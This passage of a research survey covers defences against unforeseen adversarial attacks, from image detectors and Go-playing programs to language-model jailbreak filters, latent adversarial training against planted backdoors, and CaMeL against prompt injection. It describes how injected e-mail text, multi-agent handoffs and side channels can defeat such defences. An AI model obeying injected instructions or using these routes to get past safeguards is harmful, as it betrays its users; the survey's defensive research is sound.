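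In April 2020 the organisers said they were checking this result and preparing to launch the full contest, according to a status note preserved by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The code was last changed in September 2020, and a later listing of *unrestricted adversarial examples* shows nothing newer. The full contest apparently never began, so the 100% is evidence only about three attacks that the defenders knew in advance.

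### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Many researchers have built detectors that flag attacked images, assuming that this is easier than labelling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and bypassed them all. Many missed attacks even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why such failures are unsurprising. He considers a classifier that can also reject inputs. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. He proves that anyone with such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, which never abstains, that is robust at distance ε/2:

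1. Run the detector on the incoming image x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it does not reject, and return the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The search in step 2 must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Whatever image x′ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

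$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector is robust at that distance and has not rejected x′, so its label for x′ is right. The classifier is impractical because nobody can search all those images efficiently, but it needs no more training data than the detector.

A similar construction works in reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects any input within ε/2 of an image it labels differently. But the detector's clean accuracy may then fall as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

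This gives a way to check claims about detectors. If a designer reports 75% accuracy at a radius of 2.9, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defence, the claim implies that a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a radius of 1.45 exists. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than the best known at the time. The table shows four of the 14, followed by a detector with a certificate.

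| Images and norm | Detector's radius | Accuracy claimed with detection (%) | Best classifier at half the radius (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 4.0 | 56 | 10 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 10/255 | 76 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 66 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, certified | 8/255 | 37 | 39 |

The theorem does not prove the surprising claims false, because unlimited computing time might make it possible to build much better classifiers from the same data. Nobody knows whether it does, but Tramèr doubts it because adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that the limit is data rather than computation. Most of the designers had also tested only against fixed attacks, so weak testing more likely explains the claims.

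CCAT's ℓ2 result on CIFAR-10 looks more credible by this standard. Its error rate of 52.2% at radius 2 corresponds to at least 43% accuracy with detection if refused clean images count as failures. That implies a classifier with 43% robust accuracy at radius 1, which is below the 47.8% that ordinary ℓ2 training reached at that radius in Nie and colleagues' comparison.

Tramèr's proof requires a true distance, and patch size is not one, so the theorem does not apply to patch detectors. It also does not contradict the guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues, because Tramèr's detector is a fixed rule applied to each image separately, while Rejectron selects which inputs to refuse only after receiving the attacker's batch.

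### Checking one vision system against another

Detection research continues, partly because a detector can use information that a single classifier lacks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the outputs of two networks given the same driving scene. One draws boxes around objects, and the other marks each object's exact outline. An attack on one network often affects the other differently, so the system flags images for which the outputs conflict.

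The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the shares of each network's detected objects that match one of the other network's in location and label. If the first network finds ten objects, the second finds eight and six match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75, and the score is 0.67. For the pair of networks in the adaptive test, the score averaged 0.91 on clean images and at most 0.1 when one network was attacked with PGD.

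Chen and colleagues measure detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The best of their 30 network pairs reached 99.9%. They also designed an adaptive attack that fools both networks while making their outputs agree. It raised the average score on attacked images to 0.52 and reduced the AUC to 95%, which they consider evidence that the defence still works.

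A detector can have a high AUC and still catch no attacks at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 5% of clean images look more suspicious than any attacked image, and the other 95% look less suspicious than every attacked image. The AUC is 95%, but a threshold that flags only 1% of clean images would catch no attacks. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be high for a car, since it means 12 false alarms a minute at the reported speed of 20 images per second. Tramèr left out detectors whose designers reported only an AUC, because an AUC alone gives no useful limit on robust error.

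The adaptive attack could also be improved. It aligns the two networks' preliminary outputs rather than the final boxes that determine the score, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better-designed objective might be more effective. The main tests used ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255, four times the usual radius on ImageNet. Detection was less reliable for smaller changes, which disturb the two networks' outputs less.

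## Updating a defence after deployment

Most of the defences described so far do not change after deployment, so an attacker can keep searching until an attack succeeds. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues still described the arms race between attacks and defences that DARPA had complained of in 2019. Some researchers conclude, as Draper did at GARD, that no fixed defence will work forever, so they want the model to keep changing after its release.

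### Repeating a single mistake

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, begins with the simple attack described by Gilmer and colleagues, in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, and then repeats that image. If the model errs on a share r of ordinary images, finding an error takes 1/r attempts on average. Over m attempts, the error rate under attack is about

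$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

With an r of 2% and 10,000 attempts, the attacker needs about 50 attempts to find an error and succeeds on the other 9,950, for an error rate of 99.5%. To keep that rate to 5%, r would have to be about 0.01%. Goodfellow suspects that for many tasks even the best possible classifier makes errors more often than that. As the number of attempts, m, grows, the error rate approaches 100% for any r above zero.

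Robust accuracy and certified accuracy do not measure this danger, because both are averages over randomly chosen images. In these evaluations, the attacker may alter each image but does not choose the original, and what he learns from one image does not help him with the next. Goodfellow's attacker chooses each input based on what happened to the earlier ones.

Answering at random or abstaining does not protect a fixed model from an attacker who can repeat a successful input. If the model's answers follow fixed probabilities, the attacker looks for an input that it mislabels more than half the time and submits that input repeatedly. Abstaining lowers r, but the attacker still needs to find only one confident error to repeat.

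The attack is weaker if the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. With k possible answers, r falls to very roughly r/k. This makes the search hopeless for speech recognition, where the answer is a whole sentence and k is therefore huge.

### Goodfellow's changing model

Goodfellow illustrates a changing model with one that stores every input it receives and refuses any it has seen before. The attacker then gains nothing by repeating an error, and the error rate cannot exceed r. In the example above, it drops from 99.5% to at most 2%.

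Goodfellow offers this only to show that a changing model can do something a fixed one can't, and he points out several weaknesses. A spam filter built this way would refuse a legitimate e-mail sent to two people. An attacker could add a little noise to each copy of an input so that no two are identical. An attacker with his own copy of the model could also privately collect 10,000 different inputs that it gets wrong and submit each one once, for an error rate of 100%. Goodfellow hopes for a model that changes so unpredictably that a stolen copy soon becomes useless, but he does not have one, and his article reports no experiments.

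In practice, engineers also freeze a model after testing it because further training can ruin it. Goodfellow knew of no way to verify in advance that a training method would keep producing reliable updates. A changing model must also stay accurate on ordinary inputs, so it can change little near the true boundary between two classes. An attacker could predict its behaviour there, so Goodfellow suggests that the model abstain on inputs near that boundary.

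He doubts that changing the defence would be enough by itself. He would also have people label suspicious inputs, and limit how many inputs each user can submit so that attackers cannot find errors faster than updates remove them. He suspects that a defence missing any necessary part will fail almost completely. If so, a researcher who tests one part by itself may see no benefit and wrongly discard it.

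### Continual adaptive robustness

Goodfellow's example stops an attacker from reusing one input. In a 2024 position paper, Dai, Xiang and colleagues go further and argue that a model that fails against a new kind of attack should soon be able to resist that whole kind, an ability they call adversarial resilience.

In the full form of the problem, the defender has only the inputs that arrive after deployment. These come without correct labels or unaltered originals, and there may be too few of them to learn from. An attacker who knows that the model learns from its inputs can also submit inputs meant to degrade it.

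Dai, Xiang and colleagues therefore propose an easier goal, continual adaptive robustness (CAR), in which the defender learns how the new attack works, perhaps from published research or the company's own security team. The defender can then run the attack on their own labelled training images, without needing labels from users or taking in poisoned data.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, state the definition more compactly. Let K(t) be the set of attacks that the defender knows at time t, and hₜ the model in use at that time. The loss that counts is the worst over all known attacks:

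$$\mathcal{L}(h_t, t) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{P \in K(t)} \ell\big(h_t(P(x, y, h_t)), y\big) \right]$$

where P(x, y, hₜ) is the image that attack P produces from x. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this loss is 100% minus the union accuracy. A defence achieves CAR if at every time t

$$\mathcal{L}(h_t, t) \le \begin{cases} \delta_{\text{unknown}} & \text{if the defender learned of an attack less than } \Delta t \text{ ago} \\ \delta_{\text{known}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

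with δ_known smaller than δ_unknown. The model may therefore do worse for a grace period Δt after each discovery, but only down to a stated limit.

The 2024 version also limits errors on clean inputs and requires the model to stay within δ_unknown under attacks that only the attacker knows. The 2025 version leaves out those attacks. It measures time only from when the defender learns of an attack, so an attacker could use a secret one for a year without the defence violating the definition.

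### Fine-tuning on new attacks and forgetting old ones

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested updates on CIFAR-10. They first trained a model against ℓ2 changes, then told the defender about warping, ℓ∞ changes and recolouring, one at a time. After each one, they fine-tuned the model for ten passes through the training images, compared with 100 for the initial training.

The table gives the union accuracy over all attacks known at each stage, in per cent. The last column gives the total training time for the three updates.

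| Attacks used in each update | After warping | After ℓ∞ | After recolouring | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 41.1 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Newest only, with penalty | 55.0 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 10.7 |
| One known attack per batch | 48.1 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 7.0 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 55.8 | 35.7 | 34.9 | 9.7 |
| Most harmful known attack for each image | 51.3 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 18.1 |

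The top row shows how much robustness a model can lose when it is updated. Its accuracy against warping fell from 54.5% just after training on warping to 11.2% after the ℓ∞ update and 3.9% after the recolouring update, so an attacker would only have to return to warping. Training on earlier attacks as well prevents most of this loss. The way that needs the least computation is to pick one known attack for each batch, favouring those that still do the most harm.

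The penalty is a variant of the variation regularisation described earlier. It adds to the training loss a multiple of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2 \right]$$

where the average is over the training images and S(x) contains the altered versions of x that the current attack allows. Variation regularisation compares two altered copies of an image, while this penalty compares one altered copy with the original.

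The argument for it is also similar. If two attacks can each move the model's outputs only slightly from those for the clean image, the losses under both stay close to the clean loss and so to each other. Unlike the earlier bound, this bound does not require one attack's perturbation set to contain the other's. But it depends on how far each attack moves the outputs, and training on a known attack directly limits only that attack's effect. The claim that the penalty also helps against unseen attacks is therefore based on measurements.

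The penalty helps against some new attacks. Before training on warping, a model with the penalty had 48.2% accuracy against it, while one without the penalty had 2.1%. But in a wider test with twelve kinds of attack, the penalty raised the union accuracy of an ℓ2-trained model only from 0.1% to 5.9%. The model therefore has almost no protection during the grace period if the attacker can choose freely among many new attacks.

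To apply the definition of CAR, suppose a company accepts error rates of up to 50% under known attacks and up to 70% during a four-hour grace period after a new attack appears. The model in the fourth row starts with an error rate of 30% under ℓ2 attacks. When warping appears, the rate rises to between 52% and 69%, and a 3.5-hour update lowers it to 44%, so the model stays within every limit. When the second new attack, ℓ∞, appears, the rate reaches about 85%, which exceeds the 70% limit, and the next update lowers it only to 64%, which exceeds the 50% limit.

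Broader initial training does not make updates faster. The penalty roughly doubled initial training time, from 8.7 to 17.2 hours, and added up to about an hour to each update that used one known attack per batch, but it made the model more accurate before and after each update. Dai, Xiang and colleagues likewise expect progress on unforeseen attacks to help with CAR, because it limits the damage before an update is ready.

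Updating a model saves time because training doesn't start from scratch. Training a new model on all four attacks with the maximum objective took 61.1 hours and reached a union accuracy of 37.4%. The fourth-row model ended slightly lower, at 34.9%, but its last update took only 3.4 hours. On two other image collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, retraining from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues say it is still unclear which approach is best.

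### Go programs as a test

These experiments used attacks that researchers had known for years. The board game Go allows a harder test, in which attackers respond to each new defence. Retraining should make a system robust in Go if it can do so anywhere, because the rules define exactly what an attacker may do, the winner is clear, and the best programs play far better than any person.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, learns by playing against itself and searches possible continuations before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. One opponent won 97% of games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, a superhuman level, although amateurs could beat that opponent. The opponent exploited KataGo's poor judgement of stones that form a closed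 loop. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes an earlier exploit that a single hand-written rule could block, but nobody found such a simple rule for the loop attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- Training on chosen positions. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the loop attack.
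- Repeated rounds of attack and defence. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's practice games were against the attacker.
- A different kind of network. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional network that KataGo uses.

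All three programs did well against the original attacker. The KataGo network of May 2023 beat it in 94.1% of games even without searching ahead, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. The transformer lost 2.5% of its games against the attacker, though it had never trained against it.

The attackers then trained against the defended programs. They could try any position on a program's network and see its output, but not its weights. For each program, the table gives the highest win rate, in per cent, that Tseng and colleagues list for an attacker trained against it. The rates are grouped by the number of positions the program examined per move. The results for 2022 and May 2023 come from Wang, Gleave and colleagues.

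| Program | 512 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | – | 97 | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | – | 47 | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 91 | 65 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | – | 75 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 91 | 59 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | – | – | 78 |

Attackers beat every defence. Beating a retrained version of KataGo took between 5% and 26% of the computation that had gone into that version. The transformer was a much smaller project, and its attacker used more computation than the program itself. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two of the new attackers to KataGo's training, but by May another attacker could beat it. The win rates in successive rows do not measure progress exactly, because the attackers also differed.

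*Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research, concludes from the December 2023 results that the defences made attacks harder. Searching further ahead also helped. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. However, the nine rounds seem to have weakened the program's ordinary play, since it lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo of 2022.

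Most of the new attacks were variations on the original loop. One attack on the December 2023 network exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo gave stones away for no reason. Amateurs can answer all these attacks almost every time, and Tseng and colleagues say the variations make little difference to a person. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular arrangements of stones without learning the general idea.

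The study also contains the best evidence in favour of updating. During the nine rounds, each retrained program soon beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. A defender who obtains each new attack promptly can counter it with far less computation than was needed to find it. In this experiment, though, the defender could train against the attacker itself. A company that sees only a handful of lost games has few examples to train on, which is closer to the full problem of resilience.

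Changing the network's architecture has not solved the problem so far. Tseng and colleagues cite *ResTNet*, a 2024 paper that describes combining a convolutional network with a transformer. The combined network handled a set of loop positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of their three defences withstands adaptive attacks. They still think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work if researchers can find varied attacks more efficiently. They also suggest letting the program update while an attacker is still learning to beat it, much as Goodfellow proposed.

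### When the first loss is tolerable

A defender who relies on updates accepts that a new attack will succeed at first. A fixed defence that doesn't cover the attack will also fail, and will keep failing because it is never updated. Fixed models did so poorly on the worst attacks in MultiRobustBench that the first failure is hard to avoid with either approach. The risk of early failure is a stronger objection to releasing a weak model and counting on repairing it later.

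The importance of the first loss depends partly on how many more follow before the repair. Suppose an attacker submits 100 harmful posts an hour and half get past a company's filter. The company notices after 48 hours and needs another 3.5 hours to update the model. By then about 2,600 posts have got through, only 175 of them during the update. Faster fine-tuning would barely change the total, but faster detection or a limit on posts per account could reduce it substantially. The 2025 definition of CAR does not count the 48 hours before detection.

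Updating suits spam and social media filters, where one failure does little harm, attackers reuse what works, and the company can change the model for every user at once. Dai, Xiang and colleagues give social media filtering, surveillance, watermark detection and face authentication as examples. Face authentication is a more doubtful example, because a single successful impersonation might let an attacker empty a bank account.

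Goodfellow compares a guarded entrance that uses face recognition with a detector of faked images. At the entrance, an intruder who tries different disguises risks arrest each time, so a low error rate on the first attempt deters him. It deters him much less if he can buy the same system and practise at home. With the detector, an attacker can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts at no risk, and a single one that passes may spread widely, apparently verified as real. Updating the detector would then stop further copies but could not undo the damage.

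If an attack makes a self-driving car miss a stop sign, someone may die before the defence can be updated. Updates still protect other cars from the same attack, but they can't be the main defence. Each updated model also needs new safety tests, and any robustness certificate must be recomputed because it applied only to the old weights. The few hours of fine-tuning in the CIFAR-10 experiments are therefore probably only a small part of the real recovery time for such a system.

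## Language models: training, filters and system design against unforeseen prompts

Someone who attacks a language model can write any text, whereas the rules of Go limit an attacker to legal moves. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text makes the model follow instructions that its user or developer did not intend. The injection is indirect if the attacker puts the instructions in something the model will process during a task, such as an e-mail or a web page.

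### Prompts as an unbounded perturbation set

Like the spammer described by Gilmer and colleagues, someone writing a jailbreak does not have to stay close to an original text. A limit on the distance between texts would also work badly, because adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a translation preserves it despite changing almost every word.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. PGD cannot search them directly because it moves in small steps, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens.

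There is also no single correct label. Whether an answer does harm depends on its meaning and, for an agent (a model that can use tools such as an e-mail account), on what the agent does. A defender who can't list the dangerous prompts can still train against changes in the model's internal signals, block certain subjects, or restrict the actions that outside text can cause.

### Latent adversarial training

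Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, alter the model's internal signals during training instead of its inputs. Let f be the early layers of a network and g the remaining ones. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) instead. The attacker in the real scenario has no access to the internal signals, which are used only to look for failures.

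The method might cover unknown prompts because a network gradually turns wording into more abstract signals. An English request and its Japanese translation share no words, but if the model interprets them the same way, some of their internal signals should be similar. Changing those signals directly may therefore cause the same failure as a prompt that nobody has found. The signals are numbers, so PGD can search for such changes.

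This is a hypothesis, and the set of altered signals it relies on is only loosely connected to real prompts. Some of these signals don't correspond to any possible text, so the model trains against cases that can't occur. A real jailbreak may also move the signals further than ε, in which case the training does not cover it.

Casper and colleagues tested the method on failures they had left out of the defence's training. They planted backdoors in each model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with ordinary or latent adversarial training. For text, ordinary adversarial training altered the numbers that represent each token. The percentages in the table compare how much each method improved the best available trade-offs between robustness and performance on clean data.

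| Task | Failure left out of the defence's training | Latent compared with ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 18 kinds of attack collected by Kaufmann and colleagues | 68% larger improvement |
| Classifying images | Backdoors triggered by a patch | 68% larger improvement |
| Classifying images | Backdoors triggered by a natural feature | 1.5% larger improvement |
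| Detecting descriptions of injuries in text | Misleading examples written by people | 1.1% larger improvement |
| Detecting descriptions of injuries in text | Backdoors | 1.0% larger improvement |
| Generating text | Undesirable text learned earlier | Better on one dataset, similar on the other |
| Generating text | Backdoors | Better on one dataset, worse on the other |

All the large gains were on images. The text classifier gained very little, and the results for text generation depended on the dataset. In some settings, both methods strengthened a language model's backdoor, although neither used the trigger in training.

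The comparison also favours latent training somewhat. Casper and colleagues tried several layers, chose one for high clean and robust performance, and then compared the best results from many runs. A designer who does not know the future attack cannot use it to choose a layer or a run. The researchers acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the choice of layer and that they have no principled way to set ε. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, and they did not test jailbreaks.

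*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later variant that aims the internal changes at particular harmful behaviours. The designer must therefore name the behaviour to prevent, but still does not need examples of every prompt that could cause it.

### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters placed around a language model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed them to defend against universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably obtain detailed harmful information on the vast majority of questions in a subject. Their paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

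The designers build the filters as follows:

1. They write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training generates questions and answers for every category.
3. Software varies these examples by translating and rewording them and by adding known styles of jailbreak. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
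4. The designers train one classifier to judge prompts and another to judge answers, adding harmless text from other sources to limit needless refusals.

After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Because the system cannot undo a stop, training gradually shifts from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far.

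This method can produce millions of wordings from a short list of rules, and the designers can cover a new danger by adding a rule. The defence allows for unforeseen wordings, but it does not cover a harmful subject that nobody has put on the list, even when the user asks about it plainly.

### What the first tests measured

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The participants knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 by obtaining answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

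A language model graded each answer by counting how many facts from an unguarded model's answers it contained. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail of the unguarded model, though nine answered more than six at that standard. No report answered more than five questions in the same detail as the unguarded model.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service. Sharma and colleagues had set it to favour robustness, so the result shows that filters can stop many skilled attackers if users accept frequent refusals.

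They then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it automatically on 5,681 jailbreak attempts. These used techniques and text changes not in the data augmentation, and some targeted systems with filters. The table compares the guarded model with the same model with only its safety training.

| Measure | Safety training only | With the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld jailbreak attempts blocked | 14% | 95% |
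| Increase in refusals of ordinary conversations | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Increase in computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons, about 1.74% of traffic triggered a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate depends on how many subjects the filters cover. The human attackers had worked only on the prototype, so although the 95% figure is good evidence about unfamiliar wordings, it is weaker evidence about people who can study the new filters and try again.

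### The successors in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed the design in three steps. The first replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with its prompt. This improved robustness but used 50% more compute.

They then added a small classifier to examine all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because an alarm leads to a closer check instead of a refusal. About 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier.

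The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. The probe uses internal signals that the guarded model has already computed, so it adds almost no cost. If ψₜ is the list of signals at token t, the probability of harm is

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Averaging the totals over 16 tokens during training keeps a single odd token from setting off the alarm. For exchanges that the probe finds suspicious, the system combines its score with the larger classifier's, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

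Testers tried to get each version to answer eight target questions. A "serious flaw" in the table is an attack that got a version to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Cost relative to first generation (%) | Serious flaws found | Tester queries | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
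| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Production version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The reduction in added compute is large and well supported. If the first generation still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the production version would add less than 1%.

The improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the first generation's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 queries on average. If each query had an independent chance of success, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time even with no improvement. The guarded models, payment rules and questions also differed between tests.

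Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But they themselves measured a rate of 0.073% for a first-generation system, so most of the apparent improvement did not come from the new design. The production version's rate is far below the prototype's 44%.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* and Cunningham and colleagues report that skilled testers found universal jailbreaks for earlier versions of the classifiers, but none for the production version in about 1,736 hours of attempts. All the figures in the table come from Anthropic's own testing programme and concern only weapons-related questions. They offer little evidence about a filter for fraud or harassment, where the line between permitted and forbidden text may be harder to write down.

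### CaMeL: restricting what untrusted text can do

Filters and training are both meant to make a model respond correctly to hostile text. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead assumed that hostile text may fool a model, and designed their system, CaMeL, to limit what can happen when it does.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the problem to agents giving the model the user's request and the content of e-mails or web pages as one stream of tokens. Nobody knows a reliable way to make the model obey only the request. In 2023, Willison had proposed dividing the work between two models: a privileged model that plans the task but never receives outside content, and a quarantined model that processes that content but has no tools. CaMeL adds a program that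 tracks where every piece of data came from.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the e-mail. It writes a short program that fetches the latest e-mail, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
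2. An interpreter, the software that runs this program, fetches the e-mail and labels it untrusted.
3. The quarantined model extracts an address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an e-mail address and labels it untrusted too, because it came from the e-mail.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy on recipients. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the system asks the user for approval.

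If the e-mail also contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the order has no effect, because the program has no step that forwards the inbox. If the e-mail instead tricks the quarantined model into returning the stranger's address, the plan stays the same, but the reminder would go to the wrong person. Willison's original design was open to this second attack, which CaMeL's policy on recipients is meant to stop.

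### What CaMeL guarantees

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can make only the tool calls in a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. This holds for any wording of the hostile text, even an unforeseen one, because the model that writes the plan never receives that text.

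The guarantee does not ensure that the data is true, so a hostile document can still cause a false summary. Untrusted data can also affect which of the plan's existing branches runs. If the plan is to pay an invoice once an e-mail confirms delivery, a false confirmation can trigger the payment. Policies can block some harmful uses of data, but somebody has to write and maintain them. Willison also worries that users who are asked for approval too often will start to approve everything.

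Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL trusts the user's own prompt, so a user who pastes in an attacker's instructions gives those instructions full authority. Information can also leak indirectly. If a secret is a number and a program repeats a harmless web request that many times, an observer who counts the requests learns the secret. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and propose additions to CaMeL, but these two limits follow from CaMeL's design.

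Another gap appears when agents work together. An agent may include text from an untrusted source in its instructions to a second agent, which treats those instructions as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if agents can pass results on freely, any system with at least two agents and one untrusted source lacks the guarantee as a whole, even if each agent has it individually.

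Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps all tool output out of the instructions. They tested it with five models, using 949 attacked tasks for each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

One model, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as general robustness, because large tests have found adaptive attacks that work against every leading model examined. For multi-CaMeL, the proof is more informative than the finding of zero successful attacks, because it does not depend on which attacks the benchmark contains.

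### The cost in completed tasks

The privileged model has to plan without information about what it will find. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect of this constraint using AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialists. They excluded 29 impossible tasks, which left 112.

| Change | Average of five models | Average of the two strongest |
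|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent, compared with no CaMeL | −21.6 points | −13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL, compared with CaMeL on each agent | −3.2 points | −0.85 points |

The strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost less, which suggests that better planning recovers some of the loss. These tests used no data policies, so they measure the loss from protecting the plan but not from blocking harmful uses of data. A deployed system that enforced such policies might complete fewer tasks. It would also need exact descriptions of each tool's output in advance, because the privileged model must write code to handle results it never receives.

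The drawbacks are greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan for many possible screens before the agent looked at the first one. Its plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for agents with ordinary software tools. About half of each plan consisted of alternatives the agent did not use in a given run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, this design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, though some small open-source models improved.

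Policies are also harder to write for these agents. A rule can restrict who receives an e-mail, but a click at a given point on the screen might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is displayed there. Foerster and colleagues therefore rely on cross-checks, such as querying a second model about the same screen, and acknowledge that these offer no guarantee.

Some requests don't fit CaMeL's design. If a user asks an agent to follow whatever instructions are in a colleague's e-mail, the e-mail has to determine the plan, which CaMeL doesn't allow.

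### Different attackers and different tolerable failures

The three defences cover different parts of the scenario.

| | Latent adversarial training | Constitutional Classifiers | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected attacker | Anyone who supplies an input | The user | Someone whose text reaches the user's agent |
| What the designer specifies | The layer and size of the internal changes | Forbidden and permitted subjects | Trusted sources, tools and policies |
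| What can remain unforeseen | The failure and the input that causes it | The wording of the request | The wording of the hostile text |
| Support for the claim | Tests on withheld failures | Tests by software and paid attackers | A guarantee for the plan, tests for task completion |

They also differ in how many failures they can tolerate. Willison argues that a defence that stops 99% of prompt injections is not secure, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. An attacker who sends 1,000 hostile e-mails to a system with such a defence would succeed about ten times, and one success may be enough to steal a password.

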